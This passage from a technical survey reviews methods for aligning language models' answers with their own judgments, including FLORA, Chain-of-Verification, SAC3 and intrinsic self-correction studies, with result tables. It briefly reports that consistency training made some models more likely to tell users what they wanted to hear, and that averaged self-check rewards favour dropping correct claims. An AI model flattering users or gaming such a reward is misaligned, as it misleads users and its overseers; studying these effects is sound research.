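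Rodriguez and colleagues also tested the earlier method of training on agreeing pairs. On synonyms, it raised the rate at which Gemma accepted its own answers from 41.5% to 93.4%, but the correlation fell from 58.4 to 55.0. They conclude that yes-or-no agreement gives a limited view of consistency. Their comparison is a little unfair because they counted only how often the validator said yes. Li and colleagues had rejected this simple measure, which a model can improve on just by saying yes more often.

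### Why a correct answer can have a low probability

Even a model with perfect knowledge would not show the close match between generator and validator that RankAlign targets. A good validator can assign a probability near 1 to both "heart attack" and its medical name, "myocardial infarction", but a generator can't, because the probabilities of all its possible replies add up to 1. It assigns most of the total to "heart attack" because that is the phrase people usually write.

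Correct answers compete for probability even when they mean different things. A model asked for an example of a noble gas has seven correct answers to choose from. It will often answer "helium" and hardly ever "oganesson", a synthetic element that people rarely mention. The low probability of "oganesson" reflects how rare the word is, and may not indicate whether the model judges the answer correct.

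Holtzman, West and colleagues described this problem in multiple-choice tests in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). When asked for the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it gave "Canada" the higher probability. To correct for this, they divided an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, though the model did worse on some other tests.

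In 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues derived a similar correction from a model of an idealised speaker and developed a training method based on it, FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment).

### The relationship between judging and answering

Suppose a speaker hears a question and is unsure which of the possible replies are valid. Let v be a list that marks every reply y as valid (v_y = 1) or invalid (v_y = 0). If the question asks for a noble gas, one list might mark only the noble gases as valid, while another wrongly includes hydrogen. The speaker gives each list a probability p(v) of being correct.

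As a validator, the speaker judges y correct with a probability equal to the total for all the lists that mark it valid:

p_V(y) = Σ p(v), over lists with v_y = 1

When someone asks for a correct answer, the speaker draws a list at random according to p(v), then chooses a valid reply from it with probability π(y | v). These choices reflect how common each expression is. The speaker never gives a reply that the list marks invalid, so

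p_G(y) = Σ p(v) · π(y | v), over lists with v_y = 1

When someone asks for an incorrect answer, the speaker does the same with the invalid replies, using the probabilities π′(y | v):

p_G′(y) = Σ p(v) · π′(y | v), over lists with v_y = 0

Dividing p_G(y) by p_V(y) gives the average of π(y | v) over the lists that mark y valid. Call this average A. Dividing p_G′(y) by 1 − p_V(y) likewise gives B, the average of π′(y | v) over the lists that mark y invalid. Therefore

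p_V(y) = p_G(y) / A and 1 − p_V(y) = p_G′(y) / B

Dividing the left equation by the right one gives the theorem, which holds whenever p_V(y) lies strictly between 0 and 1:

p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = [p_G(y) / p_G′(y)] · r(y), where r(y) = B / A

The left side is the validator's odds that y is correct. The fraction on the right is the speaker's probability of giving y when asked for a correct answer, divided by its probability of giving y when asked for an incorrect one. A rare word has a low probability in both cases, so its rarity largely cancels out.

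The residual r measures whether the speaker uses y more readily as a deliberate wrong answer, when it believes y is wrong, than as a right answer, when it believes y is right. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that this depends mostly on how common y is and therefore treat r as about 1. That gives the corrected generator score

s(y) = log p_G(y) − log p_G′(y)

They acknowledge that nobody can realistically measure r, even in simple cases. The theorem's practical use depends mostly on this assumption, because without some restriction on r the equation would be little help in ranking answers. But the weaker assumption that r is the same for every answer to a question is enough for ranking. Even if r is far from 1, it then shifts all the answers' scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

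### A worked example

Suppose a speaker is asked for a noble gas, and the request is for either a correct or an incorrect answer. When it thinks a reply is suitable for the request, it chooses helium 60% of the time, hydrogen 30% and oganesson 0.4%, with other replies making up the rest. These invented rates are the same for both kinds of request, so r is exactly 1.

| Reply | Judged correct, p_V | Given when asked for a correct answer, p_G | Given when asked for an incorrect answer, p_G′ | p_G / p_G′ | Corrected score |
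|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.98 | 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588 | 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 | 49 | 3.89 |
| Hydrogen | 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 | 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.270 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| Oganesson | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.004 = 0.0038 | 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0002 | 19 | 2.94 |

The speaker gives hydrogen almost eight times the raw probability of oganesson, even though, as validator, it assigns a 95% probability to oganesson being correct and a 90% probability to hydrogen being incorrect. The corrected score puts oganesson far ahead, and the ratios match the validator's odds exactly (0.95 / 0.05 = 19).

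FLORA's ranking loss takes two answers to the same prompt. If y⁺ is the one that the validator rates higher and y⁻ the other, the loss is

L_rank = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))

For oganesson and hydrogen, the raw log probabilities would give a loss of about 2.19, so training would push the model strongly to say "oganesson" more often or "hydrogen" less often. With the corrected scores, the loss is only 0.006. The speaker's answers already agree with its judgments, so training would change almost nothing.

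### Estimating the correction in a real model

FLORA estimates each quantity with a separate prompt because a language model is not an idealised speaker. It gets the validator's probability from a yes-or-no question and p_G from an ordinary request. FLORA-Neg estimates p_G′ by asking the model for an incorrect answer. FLORA-PMI replaces p_G′ with the probability of the text without a prompt, similar to the correction Holtzman and colleagues used.

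The theory supports the negative version more directly, but models do poorly when asked for incorrect answers. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked models which of several options were correct and then which were incorrect. In one case, GPT-4 correctly named 9 as the only right answer to a mathematics question, then included 9 in its list of incorrect answers. On a scale where 0 means that the two replies are always consistent, GPT-4 scored about 40 and Llama 3 8B about 80. These tests asked models to sort given options rather than write wrong answers, but they give reason to doubt that p_G′ reflects what a model believes to be false.

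Subtracting a text's unprompted log probability from its score can help even without training. One prompt was to rewrite a sentence about uncomfortable boots as an email with at least ten placeholders. Gemma 2 9B gave high probabilities to short emails with too few placeholders, and its raw scores ranked a correct email above an incorrect one only 43.1% of the time, worse than chance. The subtraction raised this to 85.3%, and FLORA training raised it to 90.8%. Much of the apparent gap between generator and validator therefore came from how common each text was.

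### How well FLORA works

Rodriguez and colleagues tested FLORA on three tasks:

- **Instruction following.** The model writes a text that has to meet explicit requirements, as in the email example.
- **Programming.** The model completes a Python function, and a solution is correct if it passes every test.
- **Categories.** The model names members of a category, such as a kind of furniture.

The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B, with only two of these models per task, and left out cases where the validator was too weak. Each prompt had a set of correct and incorrect answers, many of them written by other models. Each trained model then scored the answers to prompts it had not seen in training.

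Their main measure is the generator's *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a single question, this equals Gekhman and colleagues' K, the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. Guessing gives 50%.

The table gives AUROC, followed by the correlation between generator and validator. "Labels only" means ordinary fine-tuning on labelled answers, and "agreeing pairs" is a version of the 2023 method. The test uses corrected scores for every method and for the untrained model.

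| Task and model | Untrained | Labels only | Agreeing pairs | RankAlign | FLORA-PMI | FLORA-Neg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 | 78.2 / 35.5 | 74.4 / 29.5 | 58.7 / 0.8 | 74.9 / 29.9 | 85.1 / 62.8 | 60.8 / 34.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen | 69.3 / 21.5 | 73.1 / 24.1 | 69.8 / 22.4 | 75.4 / 32.8 | 79.6 / 43.3 | 66.0 / 44.7 |
| Programming, Gemma 4 | 72.9 / 22.4 | 84.5 / 28.5 | 74.9 / 49.0 | 86.9 / 40.9 | 92.2 / 66.8 | 94.2 / 76.3 |
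| Programming, Qwen | 65.7 / 30.4 | 94.1 / 56.3 | 92.6 / 53.5 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 83.2 / 58.9 | 88.9 / 68.5 |
| Categories, Gemma 2 | 81.2 / 48.0 | 88.1 / 64.0 | 85.3 / 50.8 | 91.6 / 75.2 | 92.5 / 73.8 | 92.3 / 72.2 |
| Categories, Qwen | 73.5 / 42.9 | 82.6 / 48.6 | 80.1 / 56.6 | 88.2 / 70.4 | 87.3 / 69.4 | 88.2 / 69.4 |

The better version of FLORA had the highest AUROC in four of the six cases and tied with RankAlign in another. Its largest lead over the next-best method was 7.3 points, for Gemma 4 on programming. The largest gains in correlation were about 27 points, in the first and third rows.

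The choice of version matters a great deal. On instructions, training with FLORA-Neg lowered Gemma 2's AUROC from 78.2% to 60.8%. A developer needs labelled answers to detect this drop. The instruction test had only 20 prompts, so its results are fairly uncertain.

Another problem with the programming results is that Rodriguez and colleagues rewrote the variable names in all the correct solutions in capital letters, to give those solutions low probabilities. Capitals were then a sign of correctness, and a model could have learned to prefer them without getting better at recognising working code. This may be why fine-tuning on labels alone raised Qwen's AUROC from 65.7% to 94.1%. It could also explain part of the validators' 14 to 17 point gain in accuracy on the same task.

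When the researchers removed the frequency correction from training but kept it in the test, AUROC fell by 6.6 points on instructions, 6.3 on programming and 1.6 on categories. The correction therefore seems to help in training as well as in scoring.

None of these tests shows whether FLORA makes a model write better answers. It improved the ranking of fixed candidates, but Rodriguez and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an effect on the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token. The corrected score can also rise because a model becomes less likely to give an answer when asked for an incorrect one, which does not improve its answers to ordinary requests.

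FLORA's tests did not include questions about dates, people or events. They focused on tasks where the validator was better than the generator. Song and colleagues found that filtering by a model's own judgments barely helped on short factual questions. Of the three tasks used to test FLORA, the one on categories is the closest to factual recall, and FLORA did about as well as RankAlign on it.

### Where FLORA uses labels

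FLORA's ranking loss needs only the validator's judgments, but the full method also uses answers that a person, a program or another model has marked as correct or incorrect. The complete loss for a pair of answers is

L = L_rank + λ_G · L_answer + λ_V · L_judgment

The constants λ_G and λ_V weight the two terms that use labels. L_answer raises the probability of answers labelled correct. L_judgment trains the validator to output the yes or no that matches the label.

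FLORA also uses labels to choose pairs for the ranking loss. It drops a pair if the validator prefers an answer labeled wrong or rejects one labeled right. This keeps the generator from learning many of the validator's mistakes, but only where labels exist.

Rodriguez and colleagues say the method can use both labelled and unlabelled pairs, but they do not report a run without labels. In an indirect comparison from the table, the better version of FLORA improved AUROC over labels alone by 4 to 11 points in five cases and lowered it by 5 points in the sixth. This difference is roughly what the ranking loss adds when labels are available and have already been used to remove the conflicting pairs.

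RankAlign is closer to a label-free method because no term in its loss uses labels. Compared with the untrained model, it raised AUROC by 6 to 25 points in five cases and lowered it by 3 points for Gemma 2 on instructions. However, it lacks the frequency correction, and labels may still have influenced which pairs it trained on. The results suggest that a model's own judgments can improve its ranking of answers, but they don't show how much FLORA would achieve with those judgments alone.

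### When the validator is wrong

If the validator scores a wrong answer above the right one and no label contradicts that ranking, the ranking loss makes the wrong answer more likely relative to the right one. For example, if the validator gave a high probability to hydrogen being a noble gas and a low probability to oganesson being one, the loss would train the generator to answer "hydrogen".

Such mistakes are common. Before training, Gemma 2's validator had an AUROC of 78.4% on instructions, meaning it ranked about 22% of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers the wrong way round. The corrected generator it was supposed to teach was already almost as good. After training with FLORA-PMI, the generator reached 85.1% and the validator 79.4%, so the generator can't simply have copied the validator's ranking. The labels probably account for some of the difference.

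A model can also learn from labels that contain errors if the errors cancel out. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied this in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They trained models on mathematics problems, using each model's own most common answer to a problem as the training label, called a *pseudo-label*. They compared how these labels changed the model with how correct labels changed it.

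Each training step combines the changes from many problems. When a problem's pseudo-label was wrong, the combined step still made the right answer more likely in 82% of cases, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the error. If a share ε of the rewards is wrong at random, the average step shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its correct size but keeps its direction. Wilson and colleagues found that the direction stayed the same when they flipped 30% of the rewards at random. When they instead flipped 30% by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, the errors added up and ruined the direction.

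The 30% figure comes from majority votes on mathematics problems, so it may not apply to FLORA, which uses a validator's judgments of facts. The distinction between scattered and shared errors probably still applies. A validator's mistakes may largely cancel out if they come from uncertainty about many unrelated facts. But if it consistently picks familiar names or repeats popular misconceptions, training on more of its judgments will reinforce the same mistake.

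Asking the validator repeatedly helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has a model judge each answer several times and keeps only the answers on which enough verdicts agree. Requiring more agreement made the remaining verdicts more accurate on logic puzzles. But a model that believes a misconception can repeat it in every verdict, and the wrong answer would then pass the filter with high confidence.

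Once the generator has learned an error from the validator, comparing the two no longer reveals it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) is about this link between agreement and mistakes. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which consistency training made specially prepared models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. They advise combining consistency with other training objectives, which FLORA does by including labels. However, the labels make it partly dependent on outside facts, and the idea was attractive because it avoided that dependence.

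## Checking a draft with separate questions

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use its answers to separate questions to correct each text it writes. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known method of this kind in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. One model carries out every step, without a search engine or reference works.

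### From draft to corrected text

In the paper's example, a user asks the model to name some politicians born in New York. The model first drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. It then reads the request and the draft, and writes questions to test the claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" It answers that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens (part of New York City) and Bloomberg in Boston. Finally, it reads the draft together with these questions and answers, and writes a new list that leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg but keeps Trump, followed by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

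For biographies, the prompt for the last step describes the answers as coming "from another source" and includes worked examples of keeping what the two sources agree on. The model therefore tends to drop disputed details, even those that were correct in the draft.

### What hiding the draft adds

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried several ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in its context. In the two-step version, the model answers all the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version asks each question in its own prompt, without the draft or the other questions. A further version also has the model compare each answer with the draft and label the claim consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent before rewriting the draft.

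The researchers tested these versions on Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023, with four kinds of request. The first was for people with a given profession who were born in a given city. The second was for members of a Wikipedia category, such as Mexican animated horror films. The third was for biographies, which an automatic checker compared with retrieved text. The fourth was factual questions with several answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year.

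| Version | Birthplace lists: right names | Category lists: right entries | Biographies: true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint (draft visible) | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step (draft hidden, questions together) | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored (draft hidden, each question alone) | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | – | – | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks. It helped most on the category lists, where checking with the draft in view gained 3 points and hiding it gained another 6 or 7. Giving each question its own prompt made no clear further difference on the lists. On the 56 birthplace requests, the two-step and factored versions both kept about 21 right names, but the factored version kept about six more wrong ones. On the questions with several answers, which the table leaves out, half of the model's answers were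 right in both the joint and factored versions, up from 40% without checking. The factored version gave 46% of the expected answers, and the joint version gave 42%.

Two-step checking also removed more than a third of the correct names from the birthplace lists, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small. The lists contained about 33 correct names and 165 wrong ones in total before checking, compared with 21 and 38 afterwards.

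The model's separate answers explain both the gain and the loss. Only about 17% of the people in the drafts belonged on the list, but the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly when asked about each person separately. So for at least 53% of the names, only the separate answer was right. In the example based on SLAQ's typical scores, that was true of 15% of facts. The gap is probably so wide because the model has to recall people from a city to write the list, but a city from a person to answer the checking question. Calderon and colleagues found that recall depends heavily on the direction of the question.

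A wrong answer to a checking question often does no harm if the name doesn't belong on the list. For example, if the model answers that a politician born in Chicago was born in Denver, the answer still supports removing that person from a list of politicians born in New York. But if the name does belong, a wrong answer can lead the model to remove it. We could therefore expect a model that gets 30% of birthplaces wrong to lose about 30% of its correct names, which is close to the actual loss.

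The most accurate version reduced the average number of claims per biography from 16.6 to 12.3. It removed more than half of the false claims (from roughly 7.3 per biography to 3.5) and lost only about half a true claim. Most of the improvement over the joint version came from the explicit comparison, which added 7.7 points, while hiding the draft added 2.9. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test the explicit comparison when the model could see the draft while answering, so it may work this well only when the answers are independent.

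Open questions also worked slightly better than yes-or-no questions. In the factored version, they left 22% of the entries on the category lists correct, compared with 19%. ChatGPT gave the right date, 29 July 1957, when asked for the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida's birth date, but it also said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July. It said yes when asked whether John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then named the hospital in Washington where he was born. A yes-or-no question puts the suspect claim back into the context, and hiding the draft is meant to keep it out.

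### Deleting what the model contradicts

Mündler and colleagues check each sentence of a text against a newly written one, instead of writing questions. A small program extracts a subject, a relation and an object from the sentence, such as "he", "was born" and "August 15, 1955". It then removes the object, and the model writes a new sentence to fill the gap. An analyzer model explains whether the two sentences conflict, then answers yes or no. If they do, the analyzer deletes the conflicting detail. After three rounds, the method drops any sentence the analyzer still flags.

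The researchers had four models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. The method produced a contradiction for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, 15.7% of GPT-4's and 22.9% of those by Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When ChatGPT analyzed its own text, 84.2% of the contradictions it reported were real, and it found 83.2% of the real ones. The *F1 score*, which combines these two rates, was 83.7%. When ChatGPT analyzed the other models' texts, the F1 score was about 80%.

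Editing removed 89.5% of the contradictions from ChatGPT's text and 76.3% from GPT-4's. Mündler and colleagues also report that the edited texts kept between 95.1% and 100.8% of their informative facts, depending on the model. But they count a sentence as informative if it leads to no contradiction, so deleting a correct date does not lower the score. For example, "William T. Freeman was born in the United States" counts as informative, while the original sentence, which included his date of birth, did not. In about 37% of ChatGPT's contradictions, one of the two sentences was true. When that was the original sentence, the edit could remove a correct detail.

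The method needs a capable analyzer. Llama 2 70B found only 45.8% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text, and Vicuna found 25.1%. It also takes a lot of computation, since detection alone used about 79 times as many tokens as writing the text.

The new sentence is not independent of the draft, because the model sees everything that came before the sentence under test. Suppose a text says that 9677 is not prime and then gives a false factorisation. When the model writes a new version of the factorisation, it has to name factors of a number that the text has just called composite. If it names the same factors, no contradiction appears. If it names different ones, the analyzer may delete the factors, but the false claim that 9677 is not prime stays. Asking about a factor in a separate question, without showing the model the draft, avoids this problem.

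### Repeating, rephrasing and reversing a question

A simpler check is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a sign of error. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can miss an error the model repeats. The number 3691 is prime, but when asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", a model answered no, giving 7 and 13 as factors. It answered no again on further attempts, once giving 7 and 19 instead.

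Repeated sampling measures how likely an answer is for one prompt. If the model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95, four more samples will all repeat it 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Hundreds of samples would give a better estimate of the 0.95, but would not show whether the answer is true. A program that looks for disagreement between samples can also flag a correct answer. In one case, ChatGPT's most probable answer to a question about US senators was right, but random sampling produced several wrong ones.

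SAC3 therefore changes the question. The model writes several versions with the same meaning, and a second prompt checks that the meaning really is the same. For 3691, one version was "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" The model answered yes to all three rewordings, which contradicted its original answer. With k rewordings and n sampled answers to each, the score is

Z = (1 / (n · k)) · Σ C(original question and answer, new question and answer)

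where C is 0 if the two question-answer pairs mean the same and 1 if they don't. Comparing whole pairs is necessary because "yes" to one wording can agree with "no" to another. A high Z suggests that the original answer is false. The full method can also put the questions to a second model, although that model may contribute knowledge the first one lacks.

SAC3 separated true from false answers with AUROCs of 99.4% and 97.0% on two sets of yes-or-no questions. On two sets of open questions it reached 88.0% and 77.2%, 13.8 and 6.7 points higher than repeated sampling. The results for open questions are more informative because one of the yes-or-no sets uses only prime numbers, as the snowballing experiment did. A program that flagged every "no" would have scored 100% on that set.

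Rewording may help less with questions that need a name or a date. Calderon and colleagues found that rewording made no significant difference to whether models recalled a fact. The 3691 question is different because the model answers yes or no in its first word, and a small change in the question's wording can change that answer.

A check can reverse the original question instead of just rewording it. The birthplace check does this by turning "Who was born in New York?" into "Where was this person born?" Dhuliawala and colleagues describe earlier work that did something similar with mathematics problems. The model is given its own answer and the problem with part of it hidden, and has to reconstruct the hidden part. If it can't, the answer is suspect. The model can't pass a reversed check just by repeating its earlier words. But one direction is often harder than the other, so the model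 may fail because the reversed question is hard, even when the original claim is correct.

### Asking the model to reconsider

All of these methods hide at least the claim being tested from the model. The obvious alternative is to ask the model to review its answer in the same conversation. This is called *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no outside feedback, search results or tools.

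Early reports of large gains from self-correction depended on outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised an answer only if it was wrong. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in up to two rounds. Random guessing would have raised it almost as much, to 87.9%, because each question has five options and two guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the errors.

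Accuracy fell when the models reviewed their answers without the correct ones. After one round, GPT-3.5's score on the same test dropped from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after a second. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct.

The wording of the request had a large effect. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to find the problems with its answer if it was wrong, its CommonSenseQA accuracy fell from 84.0% to 74.5% in the first round. When they asked it to verify the answer and explain, accuracy fell only to 81.5%, then recovered to 83.5% in the second round. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports that every model it tested improved when the prompt was neutral and the model always output its most probable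 token. Huang and colleagues' results don't support this as a general rule. Under the same conditions, their mildest prompt lowered Llama 2's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 62.0% to 58.0%, then to 41.5%.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested a shorter challenge in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*. They asked models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and replied to every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The share of wrong answers that each model fixed, shown in the table, is calculated from the other published figures.

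| Model | Accuracy before | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 11.3% | 29% | 79.2% |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 13.2% | 37% | 78.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 34.0% | 52% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 58.8% | 68% | 49.2% |

Llama changed most of its answers, whether they were right or wrong, and ended up about as accurate as a coin toss. GPT-4o was much more selective. It changed wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones, and still lost accuracy, because it had far more right answers to lose. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, o the share of these that the model overturns, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes, then

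change in accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · o

With a = 0.841 and o = 0.113, GPT-4o would have needed to fix about 60% of its wrong answers to break even. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also treats keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones as separate abilities. A model can be fairly good at both and still lower its accuracy if its first answers are usually right.

Models also revise free-text and multiple-choice answers differently. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six small and mid-sized models the same questions in both formats and let them revise up to five times. In free text, the models changed their answers often. The first round or two fixed many errors, but later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. In multiple choice, the models rarely changed an answer, so they kept most of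 the right ones and seldom corrected the wrong ones.

That stability seems to conflict with GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, which is also multiple choice. But the two studies used different models, questions and prompts. Rahmani and colleagues only told the model to review its previous responses and give a final answer, while Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a critique of its answer first. That critique stays in the model's context and could lead it to choose another option.

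The most recent results are more favourable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. One was SAT, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a logical formula. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution is easy. Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. All the figures below are shares of the full set of questions.

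| Task and model | Right at first | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 92.7% |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
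| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

Revision did almost no harm on SAT problems, because a model can test its answer against the formula. Song and colleagues found the same difference between Sudoku and factual questions when they had models filter their own answers.

The HLE gains are less impressive than they look, because Claude Haiku overturned 77% of its correct first answers and DeepSeek overturned 63%. Their scores still rose, mainly because they had few correct answers to lose. Gemini started with a higher score, and its new errors nearly cancelled out its fixes.

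Across about 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle, revision tended to help more where two other models had rated the answers easier to verify. Stav and colleagues did not test long factual texts. Revision would probably help a biography less than a logic puzzle, because a model can't check a date of birth against anything else in the text.

Revising too much can also be specific to one model on one task. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889, while the other four models improved.

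### Seeing the answer, pressure to change it, and missing knowledge

A model may fail to correct itself in a conversation because its earlier answer is in its context, because it was asked to think again, or because it lacks the knowledge. These causes need different remedies, and some experiments distinguish between them.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied the first two independently in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. In a second turn, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They also gave it advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5%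 when it was hidden. When the first answer was shown and the advice agreed or was blank, Gemma never changed its answer.

Seeing the earlier answer therefore makes a model more likely to repeat it. This fits the results of Chain-of-Verification, where checking worked less well when the model could see the draft. Models change their answers more often when the earlier answer is hidden, but this doesn't prove that their judgment is better. Part of the difference is random variation, since the program sampled its tokens and a model that can't see its first answer can't copy it.

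Criticism has the opposite effect. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, even after accounting for the adviser's stated accuracy. The question "Are you sure?" can have a similar effect, though it contains no information about the answer. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tracked how strongly Llama 3 8B favoured the right answer at each layer, and found that the pattern after "Are you sure?" was close to the pattern after "You are wrong."

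Their remedies also suggest that many of these reversals have little to do with what the model knows. Repeating the original question after the challenge cut the share of right answers that GPT-4o overturned from 11.3% to 6.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell only from 58.8% to 52.8%. Fine-tuning on examples in which the model kept a right answer under challenge, ten for GPT-4o and four for Llama, brought the share to zero for both. Both fine-tuned models were also slightly more accurate after the challenge than before it. So few examples could teach a model how to respond to a challenge, but hardly new facts about thousands of questions.

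Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates missing knowledge from the effect of a model's own text. He placed the same error either in the model's reply or in the user's message and recorded how often the model still reached the right final answer. In the simplest case, the error is "The answer is 3" in response to 1 + 1. His measure of the *blind spot* is

1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's reply) / (success rate when it is in the user's message)

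A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, it was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, so they were often capable of correcting their own errors. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. A typical fine-tuning example for models without reasoning training contains no words like "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens.

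These errors were planted, and many were easy to recognise. But when Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

That range is probably too low for isolated questions. An error moved into the user's message is still in the context, where the model may accept it, while an isolated open question leaves the error out. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its snowballed errors when asked about them separately, but those errors came from questions designed to produce them. The share for an ordinary draft probably lies between that range and 87%, depending on how many of the draft's errors come from the surrounding text.

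Hiding the draft and asking a neutral question keep the model from being biased toward or against its earlier answer, but they don't supply a fact it lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm a wrong answer when the model lacks the relevant fact, especially in fields like engineering, where details are specialised and change often. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' test on writing biographies, Llama with checking was more accurate overall than PerplexityAI, which searches the web, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts.

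## Rewarding long answers with the model's own fact checks

A program that checks drafts with separate questions must repeat the checks for every text. A developer can instead run the checks during training and reward the model for drafts that pass, so that it later writes more accurate text without them. Some methods similarly train a model to rank short answers by its own judgments, but a long answer usually mixes right and wrong claims.

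### From claims to a preference pair

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues have a model write several texts for the same request, such as ten short biographies of one person. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 splits each text into single claims and turns each claim into a standalone question. A model answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the matching answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the text's score is the average over all its claims. For every pair of texts with different scores, they train the model to prefer the higher-scoring one.

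Suppose a model writes three biographies of Yo-Yo Ma, a cellist born in Paris in 1955. When asked separately, 20 times per question, it answers "Paris" 18 times, "1955" 12 times, "1951" three times and "cello" every time. The table scores each claim by the share of these separate answers that agree with it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Text | City | Year | Instrument | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
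| A: "a cellist, born in Paris in 1955" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| B: "a flutist, born in Paris in 1951" | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| C: "a cellist, born in Paris" | 0.90 | – | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Preferring A to B teaches the model to write the answer it gives when asked separately. But C also scores higher than A, which teaches the model to leave out a correct date. Removing any claim that scores below a text's average raises the average, so an average score favours shorter texts even when every claim is true.

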